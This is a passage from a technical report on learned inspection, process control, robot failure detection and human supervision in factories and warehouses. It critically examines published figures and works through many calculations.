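The Bosch team then added ten fixed rules from the company's existing quality standards. For example, the rules allow one very small mark near the sealing line, but not two. Elsewhere on the lower seat, they allow slightly larger marks, up to a total of five in one image. With all ten rules applied, false rejects fell from 159 to 30, or from 57.6 to 10.9 percent, and the station still caught every defective needle. The networks and their detections did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the rules.

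The station missed none of the 104 defective needles in the test, which supports a detection rate of at least about 97 percent, by the same calculation as for failure-free robot trials. The test also contained far more defects than a normal production run would. If 1 needle in 1,000 were defective, a station with this false-reject rate would reject about 109 good needles for each defective one. Krishnaraj and Chopade do not report what happens to rejected needles, how often human inspectors made mistakes, or how many defects the station has missed since it went into production. They do report that the station takes 27 percent less time per needle than manual inspection did.

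### Reducing the number of re-checks

In circuit board manufacturing, a camera system measures each joint after soldering and flags any that fall outside set limits for a person to check. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) reports that about 99 percent of these alarms were false in a data set analysed for Siemens. A learned filter could dismiss some of these alarms before anyone checks them, but any real defects it dismisses will continue down the production line.

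Accuracy is a poor measure for such a filter, because one that dismissed every alarm would be right 99.2 percent of the time and miss every defect. Pfab and Rothering instead set practical targets, requiring the filter to dismiss at least 40 percent of the false alarms and no more than 1 percent of the real defects.

The researchers trained several models on the first half of the data and tested them in the usual way, on a random sample from the same period. Two models met both targets on average. The researchers then tested these two on the second half of the data, split into five consecutive periods. One model dismissed 5 to 9 percent of real defects and the other 10 to 15 percent, so both missed the target for defects from the first period onwards. The models still dismissed at least 40 percent of the false alarms in nearly every period, so a manager who looked only at the labour saved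 would have thought the filter was working.

The problem is also hard to detect, because nobody inspects the joints the filter dismisses. Pfab and Rothering suggest re-checking a random sample, but a useful sample would have to be large. Suppose 10,000 alarms include 100 real defects, and the filter dismisses 60 percent of the false alarms and 10 of the defects. About 1 in 600 dismissed joints is then defective. A person could re-check 300 of them, find no defects and wrongly conclude that the filter was safe.

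### When lighting, suppliers or cameras change

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the data that makes a model less accurate. In visual inspection, Heckler-Kram and colleagues list aging lamps, stray light, and shifts in the camera's angle or focus as causes. A new supplier can have a similar effect. If its metal has a slightly different grain, a detector trained on the old metal may treat every new part as defective. That failure is easy to notice because rejects pile up. Dim lighting that hides scratches is more dangerous because the reject rate may fall, making the line appear to be doing well.

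Fixed rules can also fail if the camera moves. Bosch converts the limits on its drawings from millimetres to pixels, and the conversion is correct only at the camera's calibrated distance. If the camera moved 10 percent farther away, each mark would look about 10 percent smaller and some unacceptable marks would pass.

Researchers have made detectors much less sensitive to lighting. On MVTec AD 2, EfficientAD lost 48 percent of its score when the lighting varied, while SuperADD lost about 5 percent. Roming and colleagues made the stored images brighter or darker by up to 20 percent so that the software would treat a wider range of brightness as normal. The test set with varied lighting includes some familiar lighting, so the loss under entirely new lighting may be larger.

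Product variants can cause similar problems without any drift. In a pilot on a kitchen hood production line, the detector was right about 85 percent of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, according to *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026). A single accuracy figure for the whole line would not show that one variant accounts for most of the re-checking.

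A practical safeguard is to send the same few reference parts, some good and some defective, through the station at the start of every shift. Since the parts stay the same, a change in their scores means something in the station has changed. This test detects an ageing lamp or a camera that has moved, but not a new supplier's material or an unfamiliar defect. To catch those, someone has to re-check a sample of accepted parts.

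### Correcting a process after each run

Inspection finds bad parts after the factory has made them. Run-to-run control adjusts a machine's settings between batches, or between single wafers, to prevent more bad parts. Chip factories use it widely because deposits build up in their process chambers and components age, so the same settings gradually give different results.

Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, set out the usual method. It assumes a simple relationship:

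result = b × setting + offset

Here, b is how strongly the result responds to the setting, which engineers determine in advance. The offset covers everything else, including drift. After each run, the controller updates its estimate of the offset:

new estimate = ω × (measured result − b × setting) + (1 − ω) × old estimate

It then calculates the next setting:

next setting = (target − new estimate) ÷ b

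The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. This update is called an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) because each measurement's influence shrinks by the same factor with every later run.

For example, suppose a machine should deposit a film 100 nm thick and adds 2 nm per second. The controller starts with an estimated offset of zero, but a change in the chamber adds 4 nm to every film. With ω at 0.5, the error halves after every run.

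| Run | Deposition time | Film thickness | New estimate of the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 s | 104 nm | 2 nm |
| 2 | 49 s | 102 nm | 3 nm |
| 3 | 48.5 s | 101 nm | 3.5 nm |
| 4 | 48.25 s | 100.5 nm | 3.75 nm |

With ω at 1, the second film would be right, but the controller would react fully to every measuring error. A reading 3 nm too high would make the next film 3 nm too thin. A small ω smooths out such errors but makes the controller slower to correct for real changes. If the offset grows by 0.2 nm a run, the films settle at 0.2 ÷ ω nm above the target, which is 0.4 nm when ω is 0.5 and 2 nm when ω is 0.1.

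Late measurements make the choice harder. While a wafer waits for measurement, the machine may process several more with the old setting. The controller can then keep correcting an error that it has already fixed, overshoot, and correct back too far. According to the equations that Ai and colleagues give, with ω at 0.5 and no delay, the process stays stable as long as its response to the setting is less than four times what the engineers assumed. If measurements arrive one run late, the limit falls to three times.

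The controller also needs a rule for runs with no new measurement. It can reuse the last measurement or leave its estimate unchanged. Each reuse moves the estimate closer to that measurement, so a single measurement error can eventually have almost its full effect despite the smoothing.

### Predicting measurements that nobody takes

Virtual metrology estimates properties such as film thickness or the depth of an etched groove on wafers that a chip factory does not measure. A model learns from measured wafers how these properties relate to the machine's temperatures, pressures, gas flows and other readings. It can then predict them for every wafer as soon as the machine finishes it. Run-to-run controllers can use these predictions when measurements are late or missing.

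Since December 2022, the memory-chip maker SK hynix has used a system of this kind, Panoptes VM from Gauss Labs, to predict the results of film deposition. The system had covered more than 50 million wafers by 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs*. Startup Recipe reports that SK hynix combined the predictions with a controller that adjusts the equipment during production, and that process variability improved by about 29 percent.

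The number of wafers shows that the system works well enough for daily use. The 29 percent figure is harder to interpret because it comes from the companies, which published no baseline and didn't specify the measure of variability. If the variance fell by 29 percent, the typical deviation from target fell by only 16 percent. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the predictions and how much from improvements to the controller.

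Wrong predictions can do more damage when a controller acts on them automatically than when they are only shown to an engineer. Suppose a pressure sensor drifts and the model predicts that films are 3 nm too thick when their thickness is actually correct. The controller shortens the deposition time, which makes the real films too thin. The predictions now match the target, so the error continues until someone measures a wafer. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) names process drift and the shortage of measured wafers for training as two of the main difficulties of virtual metrology.

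Factories can limit this risk by calculating, for every wafer, how much to trust the prediction. One established check, the reliance index, compares the predictions of two different models, typically a neural network and a simpler statistical formula. It treats each prediction as a bell curve and calculates how much the curves overlap, from 0 to 1. If both models have a typical error of 0.5 nm and predict 100.2 and 100.4 nm, the overlap is 0.84. If they predict 100.2 and 103.0 nm, it is less than 0.01, so at least one prediction must be badly wrong. A second check, the similarity index, measures how far the machine's readings are from those in the training data. It can flag a doubtful prediction even when the two models' predictions agree, since both may be wrong in the same way in unfamiliar conditions.

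If either check fails, the factory measures the wafer physically, and the controller ignores the prediction or gives it less weight. That measurement also helps update the model. Such checks are more common in chipmaking than in other industries. *Measurement Uncertainty* (2024) reports that chip factories often use a system that uses each item's virtual measurement to decide how to process it further, but that stating the uncertainty of such measurements is not yet standard in industry or science. The factory still needs to measure a few wafers at random, because a sensor that drifts slowly may never trigger either check.

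### Learned adjustment of etching machines

The film example needs only one offset and one setting, but an etching machine may have tens or hundreds of settings that affect one another. For instance, heating one zone of a wafer also warms the neighbouring zones. The Chinese equipment maker AMEC uses machine learning to find good combinations of settings, according to *AI驱动Run-to-Run智能工艺优化，赋能先进半导体装备提质增效* (2026), a guide from Shanghai's commission for industry (上海经信委).

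AMEC's software first builds a model of the process from physical knowledge, past settings and wafer measurements. Reinforcement learning then tests settings on this model instead of on real wafers to find a combination that gives an even result across the wafer. It can search only within the limits of the hardware and the conditions under which the process is known to work. During production, the software adjusts for measurements from the previous manufacturing step before a wafer enters the machine, and it uses the results of each batch to update the model and the settings for the next.

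The guide reports that the system is in volume production on dozens of lines, that rework due to poor control fell by 30 to 50 percent, and that uniformity improved by more than 50 percent on average. This is useful evidence that factories have adopted learned adjustment, but the figures describe AMEC's own product and come without wafer counts, baselines or comparison machines. The guide also says the search for settings now takes seconds instead of weeks or months, but that applies only to the calculation. The factory still has to confirm the result on real wafers.

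### Heat and tool wear in machining

A machine tool can follow its commanded path perfectly and still make a part of the wrong size, because the machine expands as it warms up and the cutter wears down. Learned models can estimate the error from each cause.

Steel expands by about 12 micrometres per metre for each degree Celsius of warming. If half a metre of a machine's structure warms by 4 degrees, it expands by 24 micrometres, which exceeds the tolerance of many precision parts. A model can learn to predict how far this moves the cutter, using temperature readings, spindle speed and the time since the machine started. If it predicts 20 of the 24 micrometres, the control system subtracts 20 from the commanded position, leaving an error of 4 micrometres.

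The simplest use of a tool-wear estimate is to advise an operator to change the tool. A more ambitious use is to move the cutter closer to the part to compensate for the wear. On a lathe, a tool that has lost 10 micrometres leaves a shaft 20 micrometres too thick, because the error occurs on both sides. The operator can usually machine the shaft again if the model underestimates the wear, but if the model overestimates it, the machine cuts too deep and the shaft is scrap. It is therefore sensible to apply only part of the predicted correction, measure a finished shaft and update the estimate, much as a run-to-run controller does.

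The production figures from SK hynix and AMEC can't be used to judge how well the correction works in a machine shop, because a chip factory may repeat the same step on thousands of wafers, while a machine shop may change the material, the tool and the cutting speed several times a day. A convincing test would include cold starts and changes of material. It would also switch the correction on and off alternately and compare the number of scrapped parts.

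### Who changes the setting

Most of these models could either advise a person or act directly, and the factory decides which. At SK hynix, a process controller uses the predictions to adjust the equipment directly. 上海经信委 describes the output of AMEC's system as recommended settings but also describes automatic updates from batch to batch, and does not specify whether an engineer approves the updates.

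The chemical company Evonik uses models that calculate good operating conditions for plants in Germany and Belgium within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before they change anything. Daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6 percent on average after the company introduced a dashboard based on the models, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. This figure compares steam use before and after the dashboard was introduced, so other changes at the plant may have contributed. Evonik is now developing a way to send the results to its control systems automatically.

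Human approval is practical when a plant changes its settings a few times a day, but much less so when a factory adjusts dozens of machines after every wafer. An engineer who approved hundreds of tiny changes per shift would probably stop examining them, so fixed limits are a better safeguard there. Engineers usually set an absolute range for each setting and a maximum change per run, and have the controller keep its last setting if a measurement is missing or implausible.

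In the film example, limiting each change in deposition time reduces the effect of a faulty reading. Suppose the process has settled at 48 seconds, producing a 100 nm film, and a faulty instrument then reports 130 nm. Without a limit, the controller would cut the next deposition to 40.5 seconds and produce an 85 nm film. If no change may exceed 1 second, the next film is 98 nm, and staff have time to notice the bad reading. The limit also slows the response to a real fault, so engineers have to weigh the two risks.

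A controller can mask a fault even when its adjustments are limited. If a heater is slowly failing, the controller may compensate for weeks while every wafer measures correctly, until the setting reaches its limit and the process suddenly goes wrong. Engineers therefore need to monitor the size of the corrections as well as the quality of the product, and inspect the machine when a setting keeps moving in one direction.

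## Detecting failures and falling back automatically

A robot can retry, change its method or call for help only if something detects the failure. Sensors for vacuum, force and weight catch many failures, and learned monitors can catch some of the rest. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes two monitors that together caught all ten failures of a real robot but also stopped one of its ten successful runs. Double picks and damaged goods are harder to detect, and a slow decline in reliability is harder still. One proposed alarm for such a decline would usually miss a tripling of the failure rate.

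### Checks before, during and after an action

Before the robot acts, software estimates whether the planned action will work. Sensors then monitor the action, and a further check verifies the result, but every signal used at these stages can be misleading.

| Signal | What it usually shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum pressure | Whether the suction cups hold something | Porous cardboard leaks even when the grip is good, and a good seal on the wrong item looks normal |
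| Force | Contact or jamming | Cables and soft goods bend instead of pushing back |
| Weight | Whether the robot holds the right item, and only one | A light extra item may weigh less than the measuring error |
| Second image | Whether the item has reached its new place | One item can hide another |
| Controller's success estimate | Whether the task looks complete | A part can be in the right place for only a moment, as happened with two cables on the motor line |

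The check before a robot acts is often a learned score. Amazon uses one for picking loose goods from a heap, much like Robin's for parcels. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) replaced the features that engineers had chosen with a network that takes colour, depth and item outlines as input. After training on images from the warehouse, the network predicted success better than the older model, but networks trained only on general images did worse than the older model. An earlier program had chosen the 275,000 training picks, so they included few of the kind that program would have rejected. The researchers therefore also used a smaller set of random picks, which included more partly hidden items.

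Several sensors together can give a more reliable signal during a pick than one. Krueger, Rosette and Davidson (2026) tested this in an apple orchard in *An analysis of sensor selection for fruit picking with suction-based grippers*. Their models detected successful picks and impending failures with over 90 percent accuracy, and the best sensors depended on the phase of the pick. One model timed picks and slips to within 0.09 seconds of the times people had marked. A warehouse would need higher accuracy, because at 600 picks an hour even a 1 percent error rate means six wrong readings an hour.

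Warehouses usually have each product's weight on record, so a robot can check for double picks by weight, but this check can miss a light extra item. In *Grasp Failure Constraints for Fast and Reliable Pick-and-Place Using Multi-Suction-Cup Grippers* (2024), estimates from a force sensor on the gripper were typically about 10 percent off, and a 5.5 kg box once registered as 8.8 kg. For a 2 kg item, a 10 percent error is 200 g, enough to hide a small box stuck to its side.

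Some outcomes are much easier to verify than others. Hudson and colleagues report that Vulcan Stow's software tracked each item and could automatically label those that fell or went back to the wall of slots. Damage has no such simple signal, so human observers had to identify it.

### Choosing a fallback

A retry is usually the quickest fallback, but if the cause of the failure is still there, the robot needs another method, such as a different gripper or a grip on another side of the box. It can also set the item aside and move on to the next, or reroute the task to another station or a person. Programs normally limit the number of retries so that a robot does not spend too long on one item.

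Stopping reduces output the most. It makes sense when the software can no longer locate an item, or when the next movement could break something. These stops protect goods and equipment, while separate safety-rated functions protect people.

### Learned failure detectors

Conventional checks can catch a learned controller's mistakes, as Nomagic's older software does for its VLA, but engineers have to anticipate each kind of failure. Developers build learned monitors to catch failures that engineers did not anticipate.

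One kind of monitor scores how much the camera image differs from images of successful runs, much as some inspection software compares new parts with good ones. These monitors can raise false alarms because a robot can succeed in unfamiliar conditions. In one of Agia's simulated tests, two arms had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes and succeeded in 41 percent of runs. All three monitors of this kind raised a false alarm in every successful run.

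Another kind checks for disagreement among predicted actions. The Neuromeka controllers, for example, predict ten movements but carry out only five before predicting again, so the last five of one prediction cover the same moments as the first five of the next. If the two predictions differ greatly, the controller may be switching between incompatible plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right.

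Agia's version of this monitor has to allow for controllers that choose partly at random. Agia tested it on diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a sequence of movements, so the same image can lead to different but equally good movements. Comparing one old prediction with one new one would raise many false alarms. The monitor instead draws a batch of predictions at each step and measures how much the two batches differ as a whole. It adds up these differences during the run:

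run score = difference 1 + difference 2 + … + latest difference

The sum can reveal slight, persistent jitter that would look harmless at any single step. But the score stays low if the controller's predictions agree with one another, even when it is carrying an object to the wrong place.

To catch such failures, Agia uses a vision-language model as a second monitor. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It reasons about the robot's progress and then classifies the run as normal or failing. GPT-4o, used in most of these tests, took 14 seconds to respond on average. That is too slow to prevent a collision but may be fast enough to detect that a robot has stalled.

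### Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from past successful runs, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

Suppose a robot has completed 19 successful runs, and engineers set the alarm threshold at the highest score among them. If the next successful run resembles the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so it has a 5 percent chance of being the highest and triggering a false alarm.

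With n successful runs and an accepted false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the score at this position, counting up from the lowest:

position = (n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

For 99 runs and a δ of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th score. The lowest false-alarm rate that n runs can guarantee is 1 ÷ (n + 1), because the threshold cannot usefully go above the highest score.

A 5 percent false alarm rate may be acceptable in a laboratory, but in a cell that makes 600 picks an hour it would mean about 30 false alarms an hour. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1 percent takes at least 999 successful runs.

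The guarantee also holds only on average across calibrations. With 50 runs and a 5 percent target, about one calibration in 20 would leave the true false-alarm rate above 9 percent.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it and miss every failure. Agia notes that guaranteeing detection would require data from failed runs as well.

The guarantee also assumes that future successful runs resemble past ones. The changes that mislead inspection software, such as a moved camera, can make successful runs score higher and set off many more false alarms. The site then has to collect new runs and recalibrate. It should check those runs independently, because an undetected failure counted as a success can raise the threshold.

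### Results with simulated and real robots

Agia calibrated the monitors on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one, in which a mobile robot pushed a chair into place. The test on the real task covered 10 successful and 10 failed runs. The experiments first appeared in 2024, so newer vision-language models might do better.

| Task | Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
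|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated | Unfamiliar images (three versions) | 94–100% | 30–32% |
| Closing a box, simulated | Disagreement among actions | 99% | 6% |
| Closing a box, simulated | GPT-4o watching video | 77% | 9% |
| Closing a box, simulated | Disagreement and GPT-4o | 100% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair, real | Disagreement among actions | 80% | 10% |
| Pushing a chair, real | GPT-4o watching video | 90% | 0% |
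| Pushing a chair, real | Disagreement and GPT-4o | 100% | 10% |

Using both monitors on the box task lowered overall accuracy from 96 percent, with the disagreement monitor alone, to 91 percent. An alarm from either monitor stops the robot, so their false alarms add up. The failures in this test mostly involved erratic movement, which the disagreement monitor already detected well.

The second monitor helped much more when robots moved consistently but made no progress. In simulated tests designed to produce mainly this kind of failure, the disagreement monitor alone detected 44 percent of failures. Both monitors together detected 93 percent, but their false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. A site should therefore find out how its robot usually fails before choosing a monitor.

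In the box test, GPT-4o classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones, when it received only one image instead of the video.

The result with the real robot is promising, but the sample is small. The detector caught all ten failures, yet its true detection rate could still be only 72 percent. Ten calibration runs are also too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent, since even a threshold set at the highest of the ten scores allows a rate of 1 in 11, or 9 percent. The test produced one false alarm in ten successful runs, which is close to that limit.

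These monitors detect failures only as they happen. An alarm that sounds as a robot's fingers open is too late to stop it from dropping a glass.

### Double picks and damaged goods

Warehouses particularly need to detect double picks, because an extra item may go to the wrong customer and disappear from the stock records. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides images and videos from more than 235,000 picks at an Amazon warehouse, together with a first test of defect detection. Its image classifier found only 34 percent of double picks, with false alarms on 5 percent of normal picks. At the same false-alarm rate, it found 73 percent of packages that had opened or come apart.

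Mitash and colleagues say that warehouses typically need to detect over 95 percent of defects with false alarms below 1 percent. Li and colleagues measured a double-pick rate close to 1 percent for Robin's picking method. At 1 percent, 10,000 picks would include 100 double picks. The 2023 classifier would catch 34 of them and raise 495 false alarms, while a system that just met the warehouse target would catch 95 and raise 99 false alarms. Double picks are hard to detect partly because the second item may be hidden from a particular camera. The classifier judged one view at a time, so combining views might have helped.

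Later image models have improved on this 2023 baseline, so the 34 percent figure does not show what current systems can do. The more recent work on video is harder to compare. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ARMOR, a model trained to judge whether a robot has failed and explain why. ARMOR revises both answers over several rounds, then selects the version to which it assigns the highest confidence. It was trained on many recordings labelled only as success or failure and a smaller number that people had explained in detail.

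ARMOR was right 72.5 percent of the time on ARMBench and 73.3 percent on recordings from Amazon's Sparrow arm, where guessing would give 50 percent. It reached 91.7 and 99.0 percent on two sets of simulated failures, which developers created by disturbing a scripted robot, for instance by leaving its gripper open. Such failures are probably more obvious than those in a warehouse. ARMBench's videos exclude double picks, so the 72.5 percent probably concerns damaged packaging and can't be compared with the 34 percent.

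Speed is another obstacle. On eight data-centre processors, ARMOR took 8 to 11 seconds per check, but a cell making 600 picks an hour starts a new pick every 6 seconds. For now, such a model is better suited to sorting recorded failures for engineers than to stopping a pick.

Checking goods for damage afterwards is also difficult. *Kaputt* (2025) presents more than 230,000 images of retail goods, including over 29,000 that show defects. In its tests, no anomaly detector ranked a defective item above a good one more than 57 percent of the time. Unlike parts on a production line, the goods vary widely in appearance and position, so a detector has little basis for deciding what is normal. Preventing damage with a gentler grip may be easier than finding it later.

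### When to ask for help

A monitor's alarm does not settle whether the robot should call a person. If the robot continues alone, its expected cost is the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of a failure. If it asks, the site pays for the person's time and for any waiting. Assuming the person can prevent the failure, the robot should ask when:

probability of failure × cost of failure > cost of asking

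Dividing by the cost of failure gives the probability above which asking is worthwhile:

probability of failure > cost of asking ÷ cost of failure

Suppose that asking costs 50 cents and a mispick in which the gripper closes on nothing costs 10 cents in lost time. The threshold is then 500 percent, so the robot should never ask, because even a certain miss would cost less than asking. If the failure would instead break a product and cost $15, the threshold falls to 3.3 percent. At a 2 percent chance of breakage, the expected loss is 30 cents and the robot should continue, while at 5 percent the expected loss is 75 cents and it should ask.

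Many picks can fail through either a missed grip or damage to the item, so the software should add the expected costs of the two. A glass jar with a 20 percent chance of a missed grip and a 4 percent chance of breaking has an expected cost of 62 cents, 2 cents from the missed grip and 60 cents from breakage, so the robot should request help. A soft toy with the same chance of a missed grip and a 0.1 percent chance of damage has an expected cost of 3.5 cents. A single failure probability would be 24 percent for the jar and 20.1 percent for the toy, which hides almost all of the difference in expected cost.

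A robot could judge how serious a failure would be from product records or an estimate of the object's fragility. In *OPA-Pack*, Pan, Cheah and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to infer an object's inner and outer materials from pictures, its name and its size, and then to judge whether it was fragile. They used the results to keep heavy goods off fragile ones in a box, but similar estimates could make a picking robot request help sooner with a vase than with a towel.

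The rule also needs accurate probabilities, whereas ranking picks requires only the right order. Wang and colleagues had about 11 successes for every failure in their data and gave failures more weight in training to compensate. If each failure counted 11 times as much as a success, a pick that fails 1 time in 12 would get an estimate of about 50 percent. Engineers can correct the estimates by comparing them with outcomes, so that about one in ten picks with an estimated 10 percent chance of failure do fail.

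People make mistakes too, so the robot may still fail with a person's help. If the chance of failure is p without help and q with it, the robot should ask only when (p − q) × cost of failure exceeds the cost of asking. For an item that nobody can pick up with a remote-controlled gripper, p and q are nearly equal, so it would be better to set the item aside at once.

### Tests before deployment

A site can find some failures before a controller reaches the factory. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, proposes a test of 68 simulated picking scenarios: 20 ordinary ones, 15 with difficulties such as small or transparent objects, 10 with deliberate problems such as low light, and 23 with random changes in lighting, colour, position or camera angle. A controller has to meet all five of these requirements:

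| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | At least 92% |
| Average cycle time | At most 1.1 times the baseline |
| Collisions | None |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% |
| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline rate |

Passing would be weak evidence of reliability. Sixty-eight runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below about 4 percent. A 92 percent success rate would mean 48 failures an hour at 600 picks an hour. If the baseline is the scripted controller, which never missed in these scenarios, the last requirement allows no missed grasps, so the 92 percent limit has little effect.

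Seven versions of vision-language-action models failed all 68 scenarios, while the scripted controller completed every one. One of the seven, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 that Kim had fine-tuned for an academic benchmark, succeeded 97.65 percent of the time on that benchmark, which uses a different simulator. Kim attributes the gap to differences between the simulators and rules out a fault in the test setup because the scripted controller worked. But a scripted controller probably doesn't depend on camera images, so an error in how the setup supplied those images could also explain the result. Kim also didn't fine-tune GR00T for the test scenes, whereas a factory would normally fine-tune a model for its own workcell.

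Kim's search for failure conditions may be more useful than the pass mark. It begins with 20,000 simulated attempts under widely varied conditions, then runs 10,000 more where the success rate was between 30 and 70 percent. This shows where a scripted controller starts to fail, for example with heavy, slippery objects. Kim derives a formula for the friction at which one robot's success rate reaches 50 percent:

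friction = (1.469 + 0.419 × mass) ÷ (3.691 − 1.400 × mass)

For a 1 kg object, the formula gives 0.82, but the paper states 0.62. A site that set its limits from the lower figure would accept objects that, according to the formula, the robot will usually fail to handle. The limits also come entirely from simulation, so engineers would need to confirm them on a real robot.

### Alarms after deployment

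Kim proposes tracking the working robot's success rate over the latest 100 cycles, separately for each task. A fall of 5 percent would trigger a warning and a fall of 10 percent a critical alarm. Kim does not test these alarms, but sees them as a complement to monitors such as FIPER, a 2025 system that predicts failures within a run from unfamiliar input and uncertainty about the next actions.

Suppose the success rate falls from 99.5 to 98.5 percent. Failures triple, from 3 to 9 an hour at 600 picks an hour. A warning would require at least six failures in 100 cycles, because five would be a fall of only 4.5 points. If cycles are independent, the chance of six or more is:

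| True success rate | Average failures per 100 cycles | Chance of a warning in a given window |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.5 | About 0.001% |
| 98.5% | 1.5 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 10 | 94% |

The alarm would therefore detect a torn suction cup that causes one failure in ten, but almost never the fall to 98.5 percent. Lowering the threshold would not help, because exactly one failure in 100 cycles is almost as likely at the old rate (30 percent) as at the new one (34 percent).

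A window of 1,000 cycles works much better. An alarm at ten failures would detect the fall in 93 percent of windows and would give a false alarm in about 3 percent of windows at the old rate. Filling the window takes 100 minutes at 600 picks an hour, but nearly 17 hours if the cell makes one product a minute. Checking a moving window after every cycle would raise the number of false alarms, because each check is another chance for one.

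A cumulative-sum chart, a standard tool in quality control, doesn't need a fixed window length. To detect a fall from 99.5 to 98.5 percent success, the software would add 1.10 to a running total after each failure and subtract 0.0101 after each success, never going below zero. The total keeps returning to zero at the higher success rate but tends to climb past an alarm limit at the lower one, and it climbs faster if the fault is more severe. Like the moving window, the chart counts only failures that the cell detects, so someone still has to check a sample of the recorded successes.

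## The people who clear exceptions and supervise

A robot that requests help usually stands idle until somebody answers. If a picking robot cannot determine which parcel to take, an operator in another city can often answer with one click, in about six seconds. One person can therefore serve dozens of robots, as long as the robots need help at different times. Burst boxes and torn suction cups still need someone on site. Mistakes that no sensor detects need a human inspector, but people are poor at staying alert when nearly every item is fine.

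### Four kinds of work

Plus One Robotics' systems had made more than 2 billion picks by mid-2026, according to Robotics & Automation News. The company calls its remote operators crew chiefs. They work in shifts around the clock at its headquarters in San Antonio, Texas, watching video from distant warehouses. DC Velocity's *Human workers take on new roles in a world of warehouse robots* reports that the job requires quick reactions and good judgement but no engineering degree. A crew chief normally chooses what the robot should do, and the robot's software controls the movement.

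Other remote operators take over the robot's arm. The Tokyo company Telexistence has robots restocking shelves in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores, and around 60 people in Manila supervise them. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*, quoting the news site Rest of World, reports that when a robot drops a can, an operator may put on a virtual-reality headset and retrieve it with joysticks. For mobile robots, Vecna Robotics' *24/7/365 Monitoring and Support* lists false sensor readings, robots that have lost track of their position and badly placed pallets among the problems the company's staff handle remotely.

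Floor staff do whatever must be done by hand, such as returning fallen boxes to the picking area and resetting stuck robots. Many warehouses call them water spiders because they dart around the building. These workers can also hide problems. Christina Gomez-Terry of Plus One told Robotics & Automation News that people will quietly make up for a faulty process, whereas a robot may fail every time the process does. A robot on one of 16 lanes can therefore reveal a troublesome parcel type that has been slowing all 16.

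Maintenance engineers repair hardware and deal with software updates that go wrong. Plus One's hoses, for example, last half a million cycles before they tear. At 25 cycles a minute, a typical rate for parcels, a robot reaches that number in about 333 hours. Fifty such robots running 16 hours a day would tear two or three hoses a day, so the site needs a stock of hoses and someone to fit them.

Quality inspectors look for what the robot and its sensors missed, such as Neuromeka's two loose cables, which a worker found. Inspectors also make mistakes. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See (2015) tested 82 inspectors from the American nuclear weapons industry on 140 parts. They rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, but also 35 percent of the good ones.

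### From alarm to restart

If a Plus One robot's software is not confident enough in any pick from a heap of parcels, the robot pauses and sends a request. A beep sounds at the crew chief's desk and an image of the heap appears. The crew chief clicks on the parcel to take next, and the robot carries on. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, the image instead shows an empty tote, so the operator clicks "Empty" and the robot moves to the next tote.

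In Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*, Erik Nieves, Plus One's chief executive, says such an intervention usually takes about six seconds and won't get much shorter. At 25 cycles a minute, a robot loses two or three picks in that time. The six seconds may not include the time before a crew chief turns to the request.

If the image shows a burst box and DVDs all over the floor, the crew chief can't fix the problem with a click and alerts somebody at the warehouse, usually from the maintenance department. That person has to stop the cell, collect the goods, check the gripper, return the arm to its starting position and restart the program. If this takes ten minutes, the cell loses 250 picks, as many as it would lose to 100 six-second interventions. Plus One Robotics' *Robots work. People rule* explains that a crew chief can sometimes prevent a long stop by noticing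 a torn suction cup early and asking for the spare part.

Some exceptions need a person but don't have to stop the robot. For parcel carriers such as DHL, when a robot picks up two parcels at once, Plus One's software reverses the conveyor to send them into a reject bin. The robot keeps picking, and an employee sorts them out later.

Brightpick, which makes mobile picking robots, also has people handle the picks its robots can't complete. Its *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* reports that a small model succeeds on more than 98 percent of first attempts, and that a larger vision-language-action model, which takes over after a failure, raises the total above 99.7 percent. For the rest, an operator guides the robot remotely, or the robot carries the tote to a station where a person picks the item. If the true rates are close to those limits, the larger model completes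 about 85 percent of the picks the small one fails, and people handle about 3 picks in every 1,000. Brightpick's claim of "100% operational success" includes the picks that people finish.

James Matthews, deputy chief executive of Ocado, considers visits by engineers the decisive cost. In *Inside the automated warehouse where robots are packing your groceries*, he told Preston (2025) that a company is better off doing a job by hand if a machine works 90 percent of the time and an expensive engineer has to unjam it the other 10 percent. Ocado supports its warehouse robots from Bulgaria. At its Luton site, north of London, Preston watched a robot stop, flash amber for about 30 seconds and drive on without anyone approaching it.

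### How many robots one person can serve

The work that a fleet creates for its operators is easy to calculate:

workload = robots × requests per robot per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

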